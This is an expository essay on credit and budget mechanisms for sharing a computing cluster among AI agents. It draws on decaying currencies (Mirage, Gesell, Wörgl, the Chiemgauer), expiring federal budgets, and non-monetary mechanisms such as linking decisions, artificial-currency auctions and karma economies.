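AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007), in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, say that a well-chosen savings tax reduces the differences between budgets that arise when a small minority does most of the computing. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since recycling the tax pulls every account towards a fixed share. But Ng, a team member, later admitted that the data needed to judge different tax rates "was not collected properly". Mirage shows that researchers can work with a currency that decays, but not whether 5% was a good rate or whether they would have fared worse without the tax.

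Ng then simulated ten agents that received jobs at regular intervals and bid for computing time. The supply of credits was fixed at 1,000, and credits returned to a bank when agents spent them. Every few periods, the bank paid out everything it held under one of four policies. It could divide the credits equally, or give more to agents whose bids were steady, to those that submitted the most jobs, or to those whose jobs were the most urgent.

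Agents chose among four bidding strategies. The simplest was to bid their whole balance on the next job. Others considered the number of jobs waiting, the value of those jobs or recent prices. Ng then looked for an equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by switching strategy, and compared the total value of the completed jobs with the most that an allocator with perfect foresight could have achieved.

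| Which agents have the most valuable jobs | Equal payments | More for steady bidders | More for active agents | More for urgent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference, all equally busy | 75% | 71% | 74% | 75% |
| No difference, but half are busier | 78% | 69% | 82% | 76% |
| The busier half | 83% | 81% | 90% | 82% |
| The more impatient half | 82% | 80% | 83% | 91% |

Extra credits helped most when the bank gave them to agents with valuable jobs. The bank could identify these agents only indirectly, by how busy or impatient they were. Rewarding steady bidders gave the worst result in every row. Ng explains that the agents receiving the most credits under this policy also tended to bid low, so they accumulated more than they could spend. An operator can therefore cause hoarding by accident, by giving credits to agents that have no use for them.

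The timing of payments also mattered. When all agents were alike and the bank paid them equal amounts every period, more than 40% of them bid their whole balance at equilibrium, because more credits were always about to arrive. When payments were more than 15 periods apart, no agents did this. Total value was highest when the bank paid every five periods, which was also how often new jobs arrived. At longer intervals, agents ran out of credits and missed valuable jobs.

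None of these simulations included a savings tax or an agent that hoarded on purpose, so an operator can't use them to choose a decay rate. Ng suggests giving more credits to agents with low balances instead of taxing savings, since those agents are probably not hoarding. But that would also reward an agent for wasting its credits just before each distribution.

### Credits that recharge and records that fade

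An operator can limit savings without decay by returning credits to the agents that spent them. *Self-recharging virtual currency* (Irwin, Chase and colleagues, 2005) proposes a system in which each agent has a fixed budget and gets back the credits it bids after a set interval. An agent's balance can never exceed its original budget, so it gains nothing extra by not bidding. As Ng points out, credits do not pass between agents' accounts, unlike in Mirage.

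The idea came from an auction of time on Harvard's PDP-1 computer, which Ivan Sutherland described in 1968. It is the earliest computing market that Chun and colleagues know of. Users bid in a currency called yen, which also recharged. Ng says the recharge rule was different from the later one but doesn't describe it.

Fair-share schedulers, which are common on shared computing clusters, need no currency. They record how much each user has consumed and give priority to those who have recently used less than their share. They usually give older use less weight, so heavy use a few months ago no longer counts for much.

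A fading record is closely related to a decaying budget. Suppose the record *R* loses a fraction *d* in each period and then grows by the user's latest consumption, *u*. The next record is (1 − *d*)*R* + *u*. Now define a balance as *B* = *y*/*d* − *R*. Substituting this into the formula for the record gives the next balance as

(1 − *d*)*B* + *y* − *u*,

which is exactly how a decaying budget with income *y* behaves when its owner spends *u*. A user with no recent consumption is in the same position as an agent whose savings have reached the cap, and staying idle for another year would improve neither one's standing.

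Unlike fair-share scheduling, credits let users decide when to use their advantage. Chun and colleagues object that fair-share scheduling gives users no way to express how important a request is. Two users with the same record get the same priority even if only one has a deadline tomorrow. With credits, the user with the deadline can bid more tonight and make do with less next week, provided its savings haven't decayed too far.

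## What happened when money and budgets were made to expire

Mirage served only a small group of researchers. Towns, businesses and governments have let money or budgets expire on a much larger scale, and economists have tested decaying tokens in the laboratory. These cases help show whether a charge on unspent balances stops hoarding, and how people get around it.

### Gesell's rusting money

Silvio Gesell (1862–1930), a German businessman in Argentina, turned to economics after living through the country's depression in the 1890s. He thought money gave its owner an unfair advantage, because a farmer has to sell potatoes before they spoil, while a buyer with gold can wait for the price to fall. When many buyers wait, trade slows down. Gesell therefore wanted money that "rots like potatoes, rusts like iron". He proposed that notes lose a thousandth of their face value every week, or about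 5% a year. Holders would make up the loss by buying stamps and sticking them on the notes, hence the name "stamp scrip".

Gesell's aim was to make money circulate faster. The operator of a computing cluster wants to limit how much one agent can save, and that takes a much higher rate. Since a steady income can support savings of at most 1/*d* periods' income, the schemes compare like this:

| Scheme | Charge on unspent balances | Most that a steady income can support |
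|---|---|---|
| Gesell's proposal | 0.1% a week | 19 years' income |
| Wära and Wörgl | 1% a month | 8 years' income |
| Chiemgauer until 2015 | 2% a quarter | 12½ years' income |
| The cluster at 10% decay | 10% a week | 10 weeks' income |
| Mirage | 5% every four hours | Just over 3 days' income |

At Wörgl's rate, agent A would enter the thirteenth week with 128 credits instead of 130. The historical schemes can show how people react to a charge on money, but none came close to capping anyone's savings.

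### The Wära and Wörgl

In October 1929 two of Gesell's followers, Hans Timm and Helmut Rödiger, founded an agency in Erfurt to issue the Wära, a private note worth one Reichsmark. Holders paid 1% of its value each month. By 1931 more than 1,000 German businesses had joined.

The Wära's best-known success was in the Bavarian village of Schwanenkirchen, where the mining engineer Max Hebecker had bought a bankrupt coal mine. The regional banks would not finance its reopening, so a group of Wära supporters lent him the equivalent of 50,000 Reichsmarks, mostly in Wära. Hebecker reopened the mine in 1931 with 45 workers, later 60, and paid two thirds of their wages in Wära notes. The villagers distrusted the notes at first, so he opened a shop that accepted them and stocked it with goods from the agency's members. The finance ministry banned the experiment that October, and Hebecker had to let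 most of the workers go.

The mine reopened because somebody lent Hebecker money after the banks had refused. A loan in notes that kept their value might have worked just as well, but nobody tried one, so the episode is very weak evidence about the effect of decay.

Wörgl, an Austrian town of about 4,300 people, copied the idea in 1932. September (2026) re-examines the surviving evidence in *A sustainable miracle?*. About 350 residents were out of work, the town owed 1.3 million schillings to a savings bank in Innsbruck, and residents owed 118,000 schillings in overdue taxes. The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, a follower of Gesell, had the town print 32,000 schillings' worth of "labour certificates", which needed a stamp worth 1% of their value every month. Holders could exchange certificates for ordinary schillings at the local bank for a 2% fee.

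On 31 July the town paid wages with the first 1,800 schillings of certificates. The full amount came back almost immediately as tax payments, and the town spent it again. The most in circulation at any time was reportedly about 8,000 schillings. Yet within about a year the town carried out works costing around 100,000 schillings, including road repairs, a concrete bridge, street lighting and a ski jump. A government credit covered 12,000 of this, and certificates seem to have paid for most of the rest. Unemployment fell by 25% in Wörgl while it rose by 19% across Austria.

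In June 1933 Unterguggenberger described the scheme to 170 other Austrian mayors, who were inclined to copy it. The central bank then enforced its monopoly on issuing money, and the town withdrew the certificates on 1 September.

Writers disagree about how much of the recovery came from the monthly charge. Alfred Hornung, a critic writing in 1934, thought that unpaid taxes were the main reason the certificates circulated, and perhaps the only one. The figures support this view. The charge on 8,000 schillings was just 80 schillings a month, while residents paid 4,542 schillings of overdue tax in the first month alone. Anyone in arrears had a reason to spend certificates immediately, even without the charge. By the mayor's figures, residents cleared about two thirds of the arrears in the first year, so, as September points out, this source of demand would probably have run out in the second.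 The town was also spending heavily on works it had previously been unable to afford, which would have created jobs whatever kind of money it used.

The certificates did not end saving either. Holders could exchange them for ordinary schillings for a 2% fee, which equalled two months of stamps, so anyone who wanted to save for longer than that was better off exchanging them. A municipal secretary recalled that staff took their certificates straight downstairs to the bank on payday. One contemporary observer reported that holders exchanged 34,500 schillings' worth in nine months, while fees recorded elsewhere, totalling 1,326 schillings, imply 66,300. Even the lower figure is more than four times the amount in circulation. The records of daily exchanges no longer exist, so the true total will probably remain unknown.

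Collectors hoarded the certificates despite the monthly charge, which does not deter somebody who never means to spend the note. By the late summer of 1933 they had taken a third of the issue out of circulation, according to CoinsWeekly's *The Year of the Freigeld in Wörgl*. The town didn't mind, because it had already received full value for every certificate they kept.

### American scrip and the Chiemgauer

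Many American communities issued their own money in the same years. The online magazine Reasons to be Cheerful quotes an estimate that 118 local governments, 80 business groups and about 70 self-help organisations did so, though this includes all kinds of scrip, not only stamp scrip. The economist Irving Fisher recommended stamp scrip to Franklin Roosevelt, but only as a temporary measure to revive spending.

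Local governments accepted some scrip for taxes. This scrip paid interest, so holders gained by keeping it, the opposite of what Gesell wanted. September cites research by Gatch, which found that this scrip was widely, if unevenly, successful, while scrip that could not be used to pay taxes had an unremarkable record. Acceptance by the issuer seems to have mattered more than decay. Cluster credits have that acceptance from the start, since the operator takes them for computing time.

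The Chiemgauer, a regional currency in Bavaria, has lasted much longer. Christian Gelleri, a teacher, started it with six of his students, and it has circulated since 2003. The charge for holding it was 2% a quarter until 2015 and is now 6% a year, with the first 90 days free. Consumers buy Chiemgauer at one euro each and cannot change them back. Businesses can change them back for a 5% fee, but more than half never do.

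In 2015 the Chiemgauer changed hands about 2.9 times as fast as the euro. Supporters credit the charge for holding it, but people who want to save keep their euros, so anyone holding Chiemgauer has probably already decided to spend them. The speed of circulation also fell by a third between 2006 and 2015 while the charge stayed the same, so something else must have had a large influence.

### Keynes's objection

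In his *General Theory* of 1936, John Maynard Keynes called the idea behind stamped money sound, but he thought Gesell had overlooked other liquid assets. If notes carried a charge, savers would switch to bank deposits, foreign currency, jewellery or precious metals. Savers at Wörgl had already switched to schillings in this way.

Gesell's followers have two replies. The economist Ahmed Anwar argues from Gresham's law ("bad money drives out good") that people spend notes that lose value and keep those that don't, so decaying money circulates quickly. Others point out that a saver who deposits decaying notes passes the charge on to the bank, which then has a strong reason to lend them out.

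Both replies support the claim that decaying money keeps moving, but both are consistent with the saver ending up holding something else. That was enough for Gesell, who wanted to revive trade, but an operator who wants to stop agents from accumulating claims on resources needs more. Some of the substitutes for money that Keynes described are unavailable on the cluster. Agents cannot exchange credits for outside money, and the transfer ban rules out deposits with a bank or with one another, but they can still buy anything the operator sells.

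The appeal to Gresham's law also assumes that sellers accept the bad money. The law applies most clearly where people must legally accept both kinds at face value. If sellers can refuse the bad money, the spender may be unable to use it.

### Tokens that cost something to hold

Camera (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *Introducing New Forms of Digital Money*. Each experimental economy had eight people, who met in random pairs as a producer and a consumer and swapped roles every round. The producer had a good worth 6 points if kept and 15 to the consumer, who got 3 points without it. Handing the good over raised the pair's total from 9 points to 15, but the producer gave up 6 points by doing so. The producer could give the good away, keep it or ask for a token in return.

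There were four tokens, one for each of the first consumers. Nobody could redeem them for points, so a token was worth accepting only if a later producer would accept it too. Each game lasted at least 16 rounds, after which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Participants played five games in newly mixed groups.

Camera then varied how holding a token changed a participant's points at the start of each round. The four versions added nothing, added 1 point, added 2 points, or subtracted 1 point. The second column covers only meetings in which the consumer had a token to offer.

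| Points per token each round | Producers asking for a token | Meetings with a token trade | Meetings where the consumer got the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29% | 11% | 35% |
| 0 | 59% | 32% | 52% |
| +1 | 63% | 14% | 27% |
| +2 | 70% | 12% | 24% |

Consumers hoarded tokens that earned points. Producers were willing to accept these tokens, but consumers were 40 to 49 percentage points less likely to offer them than to offer plain tokens. Consumers preferred a small, certain income to the larger gains from trade.

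Consumers already offered plain tokens about nine times out of ten, so there was hardly any hoarding to reduce, and the charge did not make them spend more. But it halved the share of producers willing to accept a token. In theory, they should have accepted. A producer who sold its good gave up 6 points for a 75% chance of another round, in which the token would bring 12 points less the 1-point charge if the next producer also accepted it. Assuming that producer did, the expected gain was 8.25 points. Camera suggests that producers may have feared being stuck with a token that carried a charge and that nobody else would take.

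The statistical evidence is limited because each version had only three sessions. The drop in token trading under the charge was significant at the 10% level, the strongest result the session-level test could give from this sample. The drop in the share of goods handed over was not significant on that test, although a regression showed that the drop grew as participants gained experience.

Another version is a good test of the appeal to Gresham's law. Each of the first consumers received one plain token and one that earned 2 points a round. As the law predicts, consumers mostly tried to spend the inferior, plain token, offering it 73% of the time, against 42% for the other. But producers asked for the plain token only 18% of the time and for the better one 61%. Because offers and requests rarely matched, tokens changed hands in just 14% of meetings.

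This is a serious warning about decay for a scrip system like the babysitting co-op, where participants have to accept credits from each other. It matters much less for the cluster, because the operator doesn't mind that the credits it accepts decay.

Every token in these experiments bought exactly one good, so prices could not rise. Where they can, inflation also works as a tax on unspent money. In the cluster's auction, the operator could leave all balances alone and increase the total supply by a fraction *g* each week, sharing the new credits equally. Each agent's share of the total would then change exactly as it does under recycled decay at the rate

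*d* = *g*/(1 + *g*).

Growth of 11.1% a week has the same effect as 10% decay, as long as bids rise along with the supply.

### Budgets with a deadline

Most US federal agencies lose whatever they have not committed from their discretionary budgets by 30 September. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, explain what this does with a simple model. An agency has a budget *B* to divide between two halves of the year. Spending *x* in one half is worth α*v*(*x*), where α measures how pressing the agency's needs are and each extra dollar adds less to *v* than the one before. The agency finds out α for the second half only when it gets there. In the first half it therefore chooses *x*<sub>1</sub> to maximise

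α<sub>1</sub>*v*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + E[α<sub>2</sub>*v*(*B* − *x*<sub>1</sub>)].

Suppose *B* is 100, *v* is the square root of spending, and α is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The agency spends about 69 in the first half if its needs are high and 20 if they are low, so on average it spends 45 and leaves 55 for the second half. Saving is sensible because needs might be high later. But if needs are low in both halves, the agency enters the second with 80 and spends all of it, because unspent money is worth nothing to it. The last dollar it spends in the second half then does half as much good as the last dollar it spent in the first. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the last dollar is worth less than it costs society to provide.

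They checked the prediction against 14.6 million contracts worth $2.6 trillion, signed between 2004 and 2009. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them he received a call from the East Coast every 30 September at 9 p.m. The fiscal year had just ended there, and the caller asked if he could use the three hours left on the West Coast. His story fit the data, which showed that last-day spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone.

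That phone call also suggests why expiry is risky without a transfer ban. An agent with no use for credits that are about to lapse loses nothing by passing them to an ally.

To see if late spending was worse, Liebman and Mahoney looked at 686 large IT projects with total planned costs of $130 billion. The government rated each project from 0 to 10. Of the money in projects that began in the last week of the year, 49% went to ones rated below 4, compared with 9% for the rest of the year. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for last-week projects, depending on what they controlled for.

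A few very large failures explain part of that gap. When each project counts equally, about 11% of last-week projects scored below the middle band, against 6% of the others. The difference also shows up only in the judgement of each agency's chief information officer, not in the separate scores for cost and schedule. Still, it remains among projects from the same contracting office, so it isn't simply that the worst offices leave things late.

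It is unclear from the ratings whether agencies save their worst ideas for last or rush decent ones. Competitive contracts were more likely to attract only one bid in the final week, which is some sign of rushing. An AI agent might draft a request in seconds, but it could still run out of worthwhile things to request.

The Department of Justice is an exception, because it may carry unspent IT money into the next year. Its IT spending shows no year-end spike or fall in quality. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one department with few contracts. In simulations where every agency could carry money over, Liebman and Mahoney found that 87 cents that could be carried over was worth as much to agencies as a dollar that expired. A three-month grace period gave almost three quarters of the benefit.

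The benefit disappears if Congress subtracts the savings from the next budget. Similarly, if an operator took a leftover balance as a sign that an agent needed less, the agent would learn to spend its whole balance every week.

### What gradual decay changes

Gradual decay has no deadline, so it should remove the year-end spike. It works best when the charges are frequent. The electronic Chiemgauer loses a tiny amount every day, while the paper note loses 3% on one date every six months, which gives holders a good reason to spend it the day before.

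An agent may still spend credits on poor uses when they decay. Suppose its next important job is four weeks away. If its credits expire in ten weeks, it can wait, and has no reason to spend them today on anything less valuable. If they expire in three weeks, it will accept any use at all. If they instead decay by 10% a week, it always has some reason to settle for a less valuable use. It will accept any use worth more than 66% as much per credit as the important job, or more than 12% if that job is 20 weeks away.

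### Turning credits into lasting goods

Federal agencies could get around the deadline by buying next year's supplies this year, but the law requires money to meet a genuine need of the year it was meant for. In the textbook violation, an agency ordered gasoline three days before the year ended, for monthly delivery over the following year. Fuel purchases rise very little at year-end, which suggests that the ban works when a breach would be obvious. The year-end surge is much larger for building work, office furniture and IT equipment, where an agency can usually point to some continuing need. The larger surge doesn't prove stockpiling, since most purchases last beyond the year anyway.

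None of this evidence comes from AI agents, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. AI agents would have similar opportunities. An agent about to lose credits could buy computing time and store the result, such as a cleaned dataset or a trained model. It could also reserve capacity for later. The ledger would show an ordinary purchase and a low balance, even though the agent still held resources in another form.

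Consider a job that costs 10 credits and that the agent may need in eight weeks. If it waits, it pays only if the need arises. At a probability of 50%, that costs 5 credits on average. If it runs the job today, it gives up 10 credits that would have decayed to 4.3 by then, so running the job now is cheaper. In general, if prices stay the same and the result keeps, an agent should run a job *k* weeks early whenever the probability of needing it is greater than

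(1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Without decay, the agent would wait unless it was certain the job would be useful. Decay therefore encourages agents to run jobs that may not be useful, and in this example half of those runs would be useless. Useless runs do no harm when the cluster would otherwise be idle, but when it is busy they take time from agents that need it.

A store of results is less dangerous than a store of credits, though, because it may save agent A some work but can't be used to outbid B and C for a whole week. Reservations are more dangerous than stored results. If the operator sells days two months ahead for 10 credits each, A can spend each week's income on one more day of the same future week. After seven weeks, A has reserved all seven days without ever holding more than 10 credits.

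The operator can shorten the booking window or require each reservation to name a specific job, much as federal law does. It can also charge rent. Suppose A pays a fraction *d* of the purchase price every week for each day it has reserved and not yet used. If it spends the rest of its income on more reservations, their total value *R* becomes

*R* + (*y* − *dR*) = (1 − *d*)*R* + *y*,

the same rule that governs a decaying balance. The cap of *y*/*d* then applies to reservations too, and a rate of 13% once again keeps A below the 77 credits it needs for a takeover at 11 credits a day. At 10 credits a day, the week costs only 70, so the rate has to be above 14.3%.

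Rent on stored results could work the same way, but only while the results stay on the operator's disks. An agent that can copy a dataset to free storage elsewhere pays nothing to keep it.

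## How budgets that cannot be traded share out resources

Suppose the operator of the cluster drops the auction and asks the agents every morning how urgently they need the machines. Claiming urgency carries no penalty and can only improve an agent's chances, so all three will claim it every day. The operator learns nothing and might as well choose at random. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, use random allocation as their main yardstick partly for this reason. Any rule that relies on reports agents can make without penalty should end up equivalent to random allocation.

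### Linking decisions

In 2007 the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published a method they called linking decisions, which gets around the problem. The designer treats many rounds as one large decision and limits how often each agent may claim to be in urgent need.

Suppose B and C compete for one block a day over ten days. Each day, an agent's need is equally likely to be urgent or routine. The block is worth 5 to an agent whose need is urgent and 1 to an agent whose need is routine. Each agent has five urgent claims and must use all of them within the ten days. If only one agent makes an urgent claim on a given day, it gets the block. Otherwise the operator tosses a coin.

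A claim raises B's chance of winning by 50 percentage points whatever C does, from 50% to 100% if C makes no claim and from 0% to 50% if C makes one. The claim is therefore worth 2.5 on an urgent day and 0.5 on a routine one. B does best to report honestly until it has either no claims left or as many claims as days left, after which it no longer has a choice.

B rarely has exactly five urgent days, so it has to misreport on about 1.2 days in ten. With 50 claims over 100 days, it misreports on only 4 days. The share of misreported days shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. The same arithmetic shows how much misreporting expiry causes, because claims that lapse every two days work like a budget that lasts two days.

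| Urgent claims per agent | Days misreported | Average value to each agent per ten days |
|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss every day) | – | 15.0 |
| 1 for every 2 days | 25% | 17.5 |
| 5 for every 10 days | 12% | 18.8 |
| 50 for every 100 days | 4% | 19.6 |
| Operator knows every need | 0% | 20.0 |

Shortening the life of a claim from ten days to two costs the agents a third of what they gained over coin tosses.

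People seem to manage this kind of budget well. Elokda and colleagues describe a laboratory test by Engelmann and Grimm (2012) in which participants had 20 tokens for 40 periods, were urgent half the time, and achieved close to the best possible gains. But the experimenters knew exactly how often participants would be urgent, and an operator usually won't. Elokda and colleagues simulated budgets of the wrong size by issuing 12 claims for 50 rounds when the right number was 25, and 25 when it was 12. The mechanism achieved only about half the possible gain.

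The example also assumes that today's need is independent of tomorrow's. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* studies a single agent whose needs tend to persist from one period to the next, and finds that this persistence makes allocation less efficient. Even under the best rule, efficiency falls over time, and the agent can end up permanently denied the resource or permanently favoured. Computing jobs often come in long runs, so this is a limitation for the cluster.

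### Turning a money auction into a credit auction

Linking decisions works well when a need is either urgent or routine. For finer differences, *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) gives two general methods for converting any one-shot mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses credits. An early version, *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* (2016), uses an all-pay auction, in which agents spend credits on their bids whether they win or not. The operator fixes in advance how many credits each bid takes and sets each agent's number of credits individually.

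In a second-price auction with money, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and no agent gains by misstating its value. Suppose two agents, B and C, have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that reports *v* then wins with probability *v* and pays *v*²/2 on average. A version that uses credits picks the same winner but charges every agent exactly *v*²/2 credits for reporting *v*, whether it wins or loses. An honest agent spends 1/6 of a credit per round on average, so the operator issues each agent *T*/6 credits for *T* rounds.

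An honest agent gets an average value of 1/3 per round and pays 1/6, a margin of 1/6. If C is honest, B cannot increase this margin by reporting differently, because honesty was already optimal in the money auction. B has only enough credits to spend an average of 1/6 per round, so its average value is at most 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, which it gets by being honest. If B exaggerates and reports 1 every time, it pays half a credit per round, runs out after a third of the rounds and ends up with half the value that honesty would have brought.

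The match isn't perfect, because an honest agent with an unlucky run of urgent needs will run out of credits early. An honest agent's total spending typically differs from the average by about 0.15√*T* credits. Over 100 rounds that is 1.5 credits, or 9% of the budget, and over 10,000 rounds it is 15 credits, or 0.9%. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer prove that, in general, the gain from lying and the loss of performance both shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) describes the total error as sublinear, so it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

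The operator must know the number of rounds and the distribution of each agent's values in advance, since these determine how many credits to issue. According to an earlier abstract of the work, samples from the distributions are enough, with roughly twice the computation of the original money mechanism. *To Spend or to Gain* nevertheless criticises the approach as complex and dependent on exact central knowledge. On the cluster, an operator might have months of logs for an established agent but none for one it deployed yesterday.

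Budgets that cannot be traded can also share out goods that several agents can use at once, such as a cleaned dataset. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives agents credits in proportion to their shares. One of its example rules buys the good if the bids total at least 1, and charges each agent in proportion to its bid. If B bids 0.9 and C bids 0.6, the operator prepares the dataset and charges B 0.6 and C 0.4.

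### Half the ideal, without knowing anyone's preferences

Conversion offers little protection to an agent whose rivals behave unexpectedly. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019), in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, therefore ask what an agent can secure by itself in a much simpler system. The operator issues credits once and then runs a first-price auction for every item in every period. (A Fisher market is an economist's model in which buyers spend fixed budgets that have no other use.)

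Their benchmark is ideal utility, the most an agent could get with no competition if it had to keep to its fair share of the rounds. Write α for that share and *V* for the agent's value in a random round. The agent chooses the probability ρ(*V*) of taking the item at each value so as to maximise

E[*V* ρ(*V*)], subject to E[ρ(*V*)] ≤ α.

With a share of one third, it would simply take the best third of its days.

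Gorokh and colleagues prove that an agent can secure about half its ideal utility whatever the others do, and without knowing their preferences. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) gives an argument that can be illustrated with a 90-day auction in which agents A, B and C get 30 credits each, or one credit per day in all. A bids 2 credits on each of its 30 best days. To beat that bid, B and C must spend at least 2 credits a day, so their 60 credits last at most 30 days, and a bid of 2 is enough on the other 60 or more. B and C can't tell which days A values most, so on average they block at most a third of them. That leaves at least 20 that A could win if it had enough credits. Its 30 credits cover 15, which is half of its 30 best days.

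If A is instead one of many agents, its rivals together hold nearly all of the 90 credits. At a price of 2, they can block up to half the days. A then wins about half of its best days, however few those are, and spends its whole budget on them. If A bid more, it would run out of credits sooner, while a lower bid would let the others block more days.

Later research has raised the guarantee. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) reach 59% of the ideal in the same auction by having the agent randomise its bids. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, reach 62.5% by removing bids. Agents only say whether they want the item, and the operator picks a winner at random from those that do. The winner pays in proportion to *k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of agents that asked, so a lone agent pays half of what it would pay if very many agents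 had asked.

When there are many agents, no mechanism can promise every agent much more than that. Suppose *n* agents each need the item in one round out of *n*, at random. In some rounds several agents need it, and in others none do. For large *n*, at least one agent needs the item in only 63% of rounds, so even an operator who knew every need could deliver only 63% of the ideal. With three agents the figure is 70%.

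*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) uses a different benchmark. It shows that an agent can secure an equal share of what the item would be worth if all the agents had needs like its own, even if the others coordinate against it. To do this, the agent needs a more complicated strategy, adjusting its bids to its share of the remaining credits and to the time left. It follows that, in a long enough auction, no allocation could give every agent more than 1.283 times what it gets in equilibrium.

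The table applies these results to A over the 90 days, leaving out losses from bad luck, which matter less in a longer auction. In the first column, A's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, A has urgent work worth 1 on a random third of the days and no use for the cluster on the other days.

| | Evenly spread values | Urgent one day in three |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal utility | 25 | 30 |
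| Taking turns | 15 | 10 |
| Secured by a fixed bid of 2 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Secured with competitive subsidies | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Secured by Csóka's strategy | 22.5 | 21.1 |

A guarantee of half the ideal is weak when an agent's days are all fairly similar. In the first column, A gets more from taking turns, which requires no credits. Credits are most useful when needs are rare and severe, because a rota then gives most days to agents that have no use for them. The amounts in the bottom three rows are minimums, though, and A would usually do better against rivals who were pursuing their own interests instead of trying to block it.

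Long jobs need an extra rule, because an agent that can book several rounds at once could take the cluster for few credits on a quiet day and shut out more valuable work for weeks. Banerjee and colleagues require bids for more than one round to offer at least twice the average number of credits per round, for each round booked. This restores the guarantee of one half, and they prove that no mechanism without money can guarantee every agent more when jobs may be long. With 30 credits for each seven-day week, the minimum bid would be about 8.6 credits a day. Agent A would have to bid at least 60 credits for its seven-day training run, which is six weeks' income, so it could bid that much only if its credits lasted that long.

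Most of these models also assume that an unmet need disappears. An astronomer who can't get the telescope tonight misses the event, but an AI agent's job can often wait until tomorrow. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling* studies jobs that stay open for a while before expiring, and works out the largest share of ideal utility that agents can secure.

### Karma: credits for those who yield

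In a karma mechanism, agents earn credits by letting others go first. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* analyses a version with a large population. One round goes like this:

1. Chance pairs two agents that want the same thing, such as the right to cross a junction first.
2. Each agent knows its own urgency and balance, but not the other's, and submits a sealed bid no larger than its balance.
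3. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. A coin toss settles ties.
4. The payment goes either to the loser ("pay bid to peer") or into a pot that the operator shares among everybody ("pay bid to society").

If two agents hold 9 credits each and bid 6 and 2, the winner is left with 3. Under the peer rule, the winner's 6 credits go to the loser, who then has 15. Under the society rule, the loser keeps its 9 and receives the same small share of the pot as everyone else. The peer rule could weaken a transfer ban, since two allies could move credits between their accounts by staging a contest.

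Karma has no use outside the system, so its value to an agent depends on the future contests it might win. An agent with urgency *u* and balance *k* chooses the bid *b* that maximises

−*u* · P(lose | *b*) + δ · E[*W*(*u*′, *k*′)],

where δ is the weight it puts on the future, *u*′ and *k*′ are its urgency and balance at its next contest, and *W* is the value of being in that position. The probability of losing depends on how everyone else bids, which in turn depends on their balances. The researchers look for a stationary Nash equilibrium, which has two properties. No agent can gain by changing the way it bids, and when all agents bid that way, the spread of balances across the population stays the same. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Whether there is only one, and whether agents learning from experience would reach it, are open questions.

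In the simulations, 200 agents each took part in 1,000 contests. The penalty for losing was usually 1 but occasionally 10, and agents often had some warning of an urgent contest. Patient agents saved before urgent contests and bid more in them. The results were close to those of an all-knowing dictator who always serves the more urgent agent, and they were much fairer over time. Completely short-sighted agents bid all their karma at once, so under the peer rule a single agent holds all the karma at any one time, and the allocation is no better than picking winners at random. The society rule did at least as well for every level of patience, because the shared pot kept most agents from running out of karma.

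Agents can't get more by being urgent more often. When 10% of the population was urgent half the time and the rest only a tenth of the time, the frequently urgent agents won 44% of their contests and the others 51%. The dictator would have given the frequently urgent agents 68%. This is a good defence against an agent that exaggerates, but a drawback when an agent really does have more important work, unless the operator gives that agent extra credits.

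At the other extreme, some agents saved too much. In a mixed population, patient agents accumulated far more karma than impatient ones and won somewhat more often. The researchers evened out these differences with a tax of 0.005*k*² on a balance of *k*, which takes 5% of a balance of 10 and 10% of a balance of 20. An idle agent receiving *y* credits between taxes would stop accumulating at √(200*y*), or 20 credits if *y* is 2. Agents that gave the future the same weight as the present bid 1 when urgent and nothing otherwise, however much they held. The paper calls this hoarding and recommends letting karma expire. Its tax is the closest thing in this literature to a test of decay, but it was tried only in a simulation of agents that bid optimally.

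### An experiment with 400 people

Elokda and colleagues tested karma on 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants played 50 rounds in 20 groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, the computer paired people at random, the higher bidder in each pair scored points equal to their own urgency, and the group shared the payments equally.

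The researchers varied how urgency was distributed and what participants could bid. In half the groups, participants had an urgency of 5 half the time and 1 otherwise. In the others, they had an urgency of 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Half the groups could bid any amount, and the rest could bid only zero or half their balance. The table gives the average gain in points over random allocation, with the worst and best groups in brackets. The last column is the gain from always serving the more urgent person, calculated from the odds.

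| Urgent rounds | Two possible bids | Any bid | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate | 5.1% (2.1 to 9.7) | 5.4% (0.8 to 9.1) | 33% |
| Rare, severe | 10.7% (3.3 to 17.3) | 8.3% (−0.9 to 13.5) | 50% |

Karma beat random allocation in 19 of the 20 groups, but participants achieved at most about a fifth of the possible gain. Their main mistake was bidding too much when they had little need. The theory predicted more than 99% of full efficiency, so it is a poor guide to what untrained people will do. The linking mechanism did better in simulation even with the wrong number of claims, but the simulated users made no mistakes.

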